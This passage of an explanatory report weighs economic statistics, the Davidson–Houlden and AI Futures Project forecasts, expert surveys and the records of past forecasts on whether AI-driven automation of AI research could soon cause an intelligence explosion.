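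| Fast productivity growth outside information technology that official figures miss | Negative | – |

Productivity is the most important of these, and its growth looks ordinary. At 2.1 per cent, it is at the low end of its range over the past two years and below the 2.8 per cent a year of the post-war boom.

The trend in workers' share of income looks more consistent with Nordhaus's singularity. If the share stays at its current 49.6 per cent, 2026 will be the first year it has been below half since records began in 1929. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent. He estimated that capital's share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year and would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. At the same pace, workers' share would fall to 20 per cent around 2089. The two measures are not quite the same, but the newer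 figure hardly changes his estimate.

The fall in workers' share of income also has causes unrelated to AI. It began long before today's AI systems, and Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the earlier fall. Workers need not become poorer even in his singularity scenario, where their share shrinks towards zero but total income grows so fast that wages eventually rise by 200 per cent a year.

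He also tested whether consumers would accelerate growth by spending more on whatever gets cheaper. Across 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, the products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This is another instance of Baumol's effect, and so far it has slowed growth by only around 0.1 percentage points a year.

These tests would be hard to pass early even if an explosion were coming. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth took about 70 years to exceed the range of the chart. A slow start is therefore compatible with his model of a singularity, but also with many less dramatic outcomes.

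### Spending on AI and gains from AI

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which is fast for a rich country. Axios reports that the government raised its earlier estimate partly because of business investment in AI. The growth rate does not mean that AI made the economy 4.3 per cent more productive.

A company that spends $10 billion on a US data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, adds the other $4 billion to US output in the year of construction, even if nobody ever uses the building. The gains from AI come later, if customers can produce more in the same number of hours. Output statistics count both, so while construction continues, a building boom can be mistaken for a productivity boom.

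The gains depend on how many people use AI and how much it helps them. About a quarter of US businesses use it, rising to more than 60 per cent in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily.

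If AI made every daily user 15 per cent more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 2.4 per cent. Spread over three years, that adds 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs. So AI could be helping millions of people a good deal without clearly changing the national figures.

Profits also do not settle whether AI has raised productivity. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. But if competing firms all use AI to cut costs, they may have to pass the savings on to customers. Productivity could then rise even while investors see no increase in profits.

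### AI research in the growth figures

A software intelligence explosion could begin while all these statistics looked normal, because national accounts mostly value research by what it costs. If a laboratory spends $10 billion and makes 30 discoveries instead of 10, its measured contribution to output that year stays the same. The benefit appears only when the discoveries lead to something customers buy or use.

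METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed. Over the same period, US output per hour grew by only about 2 per cent a year, and the acceleration was not visible in the national figures.

Slow growth is better evidence about what today's AI can do than about the speed of AI research. If current systems could already do most of the work in most jobs cheaply, firms would have strong reasons to use them daily, and productivity should be rising faster than it is. Part of the delay may be that firms need time to reorganise, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. But the weak links that Jones describes evidently remain across much of the economy, and anyone who expects growth of 20 or 30 per cent within a few years has to explain how those weak links will disappear so quickly.

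Slow growth could also reduce funding for AI research. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect large gains, and they may stop if those gains take too long. Laboratories would then have to work with roughly the chips they already had. A software intelligence explosion could still happen, but not one that needed ever more chips.

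## Forecasts and expert surveys

National statistics cannot show what will happen once AI does all of a laboratory's research, so any probability has to come from forecasts. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made one of the most detailed in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

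The forecast starts on the day a laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that the laboratory gets no more chips after that and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. The 60 per cent is therefore conditional on these assumptions and is not the overall chance of an explosion. Davidson and Houlden attach no date to the forecast.

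### Where the 60 per cent comes from

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations and picked four numbers at random for each one, from these ranges:

| Number | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the speed of software progress when AI takes over | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, after allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at the recent pace, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
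| Doublings in speed from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They also assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. Without new chips, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to give three years of progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to give ten.

The first row matters most. The jump is equally likely to fall within each doubling between 2 and 32, so about 60 per cent of jumps are larger than sixfold and 17 per cent are larger than 20-fold. The full simulations give 57 and 18 per cent, nearly the same as if progress had jumped once and then stayed at its new speed for a year.

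Estimates of the jump's size rest mostly on judgment. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a tenfold jump on average when asked directly, and a 28-fold jump when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden also calculated a 15-fold jump from a Cobb–Douglas formula with a weight of one half on labour. The same formula gives a 2.8-fold jump with the weight of 0.19 that Anthropic's conversion implies. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easier improvements.

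Their r comes from a chain of adjustments to one measurement:

1. Epoch AI's data on computer vision give 1.4.
2. Better training also makes AI smarter, which doubles this to 2.8.
3. Improvements made after pretraining raise it to about 4.
4. A fixed supply of experiment compute lowers it to about 3.
5. Researchers can no longer find ideas that work only on ever larger hardware, which lowers it to about 1.7.
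6. Ideas will be harder to find by 2030, which leaves 1.2.

The doubling in the second step is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would reduce the final r to about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration. Like Tadepalli's 49 per cent of draws, the 60 per cent therefore depends heavily on the chosen ranges. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers. They are more confident in the broader conclusion that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year, but not 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

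### A forecast of automated research in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will be able to take over AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They now also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

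The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier pace. This matches METR's guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. With METR's lower estimate for all developers, the speedup from AI would be only about 1.3-fold. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks the estimate for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

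Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their own model with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
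| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research that is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods continue a recent trend without adding any further acceleration from AI. The forecast of 2027 therefore depends on Anthropic's recent pace being real and lasting, and does not require r to be above 1. The dates agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same information about one company, so they could easily all be wrong together.

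Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. Such a surprise is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers would have to be for the pace of AI progress to double. If software accounts for only part of progress, software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which is consistent with this estimate, though such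 self-reports are unreliable.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a poll held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

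To count as AGI in the question, a system had to be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. Someone who gave the median expert answer to both parts would put the overall chance of AGI at 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

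The difference in milestones explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A laboratory could automate its own research years before AI outperformed good lawyers, accountants and managers, and the panel would still have to notice and agree. But the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will advance, because Lifland and colleagues give substantial odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is a higher standard in most respects.

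The panel answered six months before METR's report, and some of its forecasts were already becoming outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. While the poll was still open, METR reported that the best AI had already reached 3.1 hours. Newer information would probably bring the panel's dates forward but is unlikely to remove a two-decade gap. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo already expected in April that AI would replace a company's software engineers by mid-2028.

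### Asking directly about faster progress

Views about bottlenecks probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute explored these views by asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms.

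| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even under that condition.

The groups differed more about the world outside AI. For every extreme event in the survey, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year, experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even on the assumption that AI progress became three or ten times as fast, because superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers to limit the effects. The survey had only 18 participants, so it is weak evidence about what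 experts in general believe, but it shows that people who agree that AI progress may accelerate can still disagree about whether the rest of the world will change faster too.

In October 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey about technology in general, polling 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also covers the intelligence explosion argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority of those asked thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

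*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

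Company researchers see new systems first, but they have a financial interest in rapid progress and may have joined because they already expected it. Academics told Field and colleagues that their peers might treat them as cranks for raising the subject. The sample also favours people interested in the subject, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many had published on self-improving AI. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining "exponential growth in AI capabilities", so a participant could accept the idea without expecting the growth rate to rise.

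### What economists expect

Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61 per cent of economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median forecast for US growth was 2.5 per cent a year, which is above the 2.0 per cent typical of official and private medium-run forecasts but close to the historical trend.

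In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario they expect growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). At that rate the economy would double every 20 years, compared with every 29 years at the 2025 rate of 2.4 per cent. The forecast growth rate is far below the 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation and Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent.

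The economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how capable AI will become accounted for only 5.2 per cent of the variation in their forecasts. Their low growth forecasts are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent, because AI software could improve very quickly while weak links held back the rest of the economy.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

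Most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, especially in mathematics. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares many recent predictions with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament.

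| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (2022 tournament) | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Achieved |
| Year AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 88% | 80.9% |
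| Score on Cybench, a computer-security test, at the end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better than the AI researchers on mathematics, but was still cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than a year later. Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. But Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on growth or employment by now.

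The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. This failure is milder than it sounds, because the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year but gave later median dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

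The group's view of AI's effect on research has changed most. In February it judged this effect to be behind the scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. In November the group judged the effect to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change since February may be real, but nobody can observe the effect directly, so a new estimate of it can move the forecast by years.

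Accuracy in predicting last year's benchmark results is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecast to trust. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's results about as well as people who expected it later. No forecaster has a track record of predicting how much progress speeds up after AI takes over the research, because no laboratory has reached that point.

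### What a forecast adds to its evidence

A forecast is useful because it combines evidence that is hard to compare. Someone who knows that r may be near 1, that compute may be scarce and that Anthropic has sped up still has to decide how much each fact matters. Writing down a probability lets others see that judgement and check it later.

Lifland and colleagues, Cotra, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, all relied heavily on METR's assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assessment itself. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, all three have probably overestimated the danger of an imminent explosion.

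METR's staff examined evidence that Anthropic would not let them publish, so their 80 per cent guess deserves more weight than an outsider's. It is still a guess, because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.
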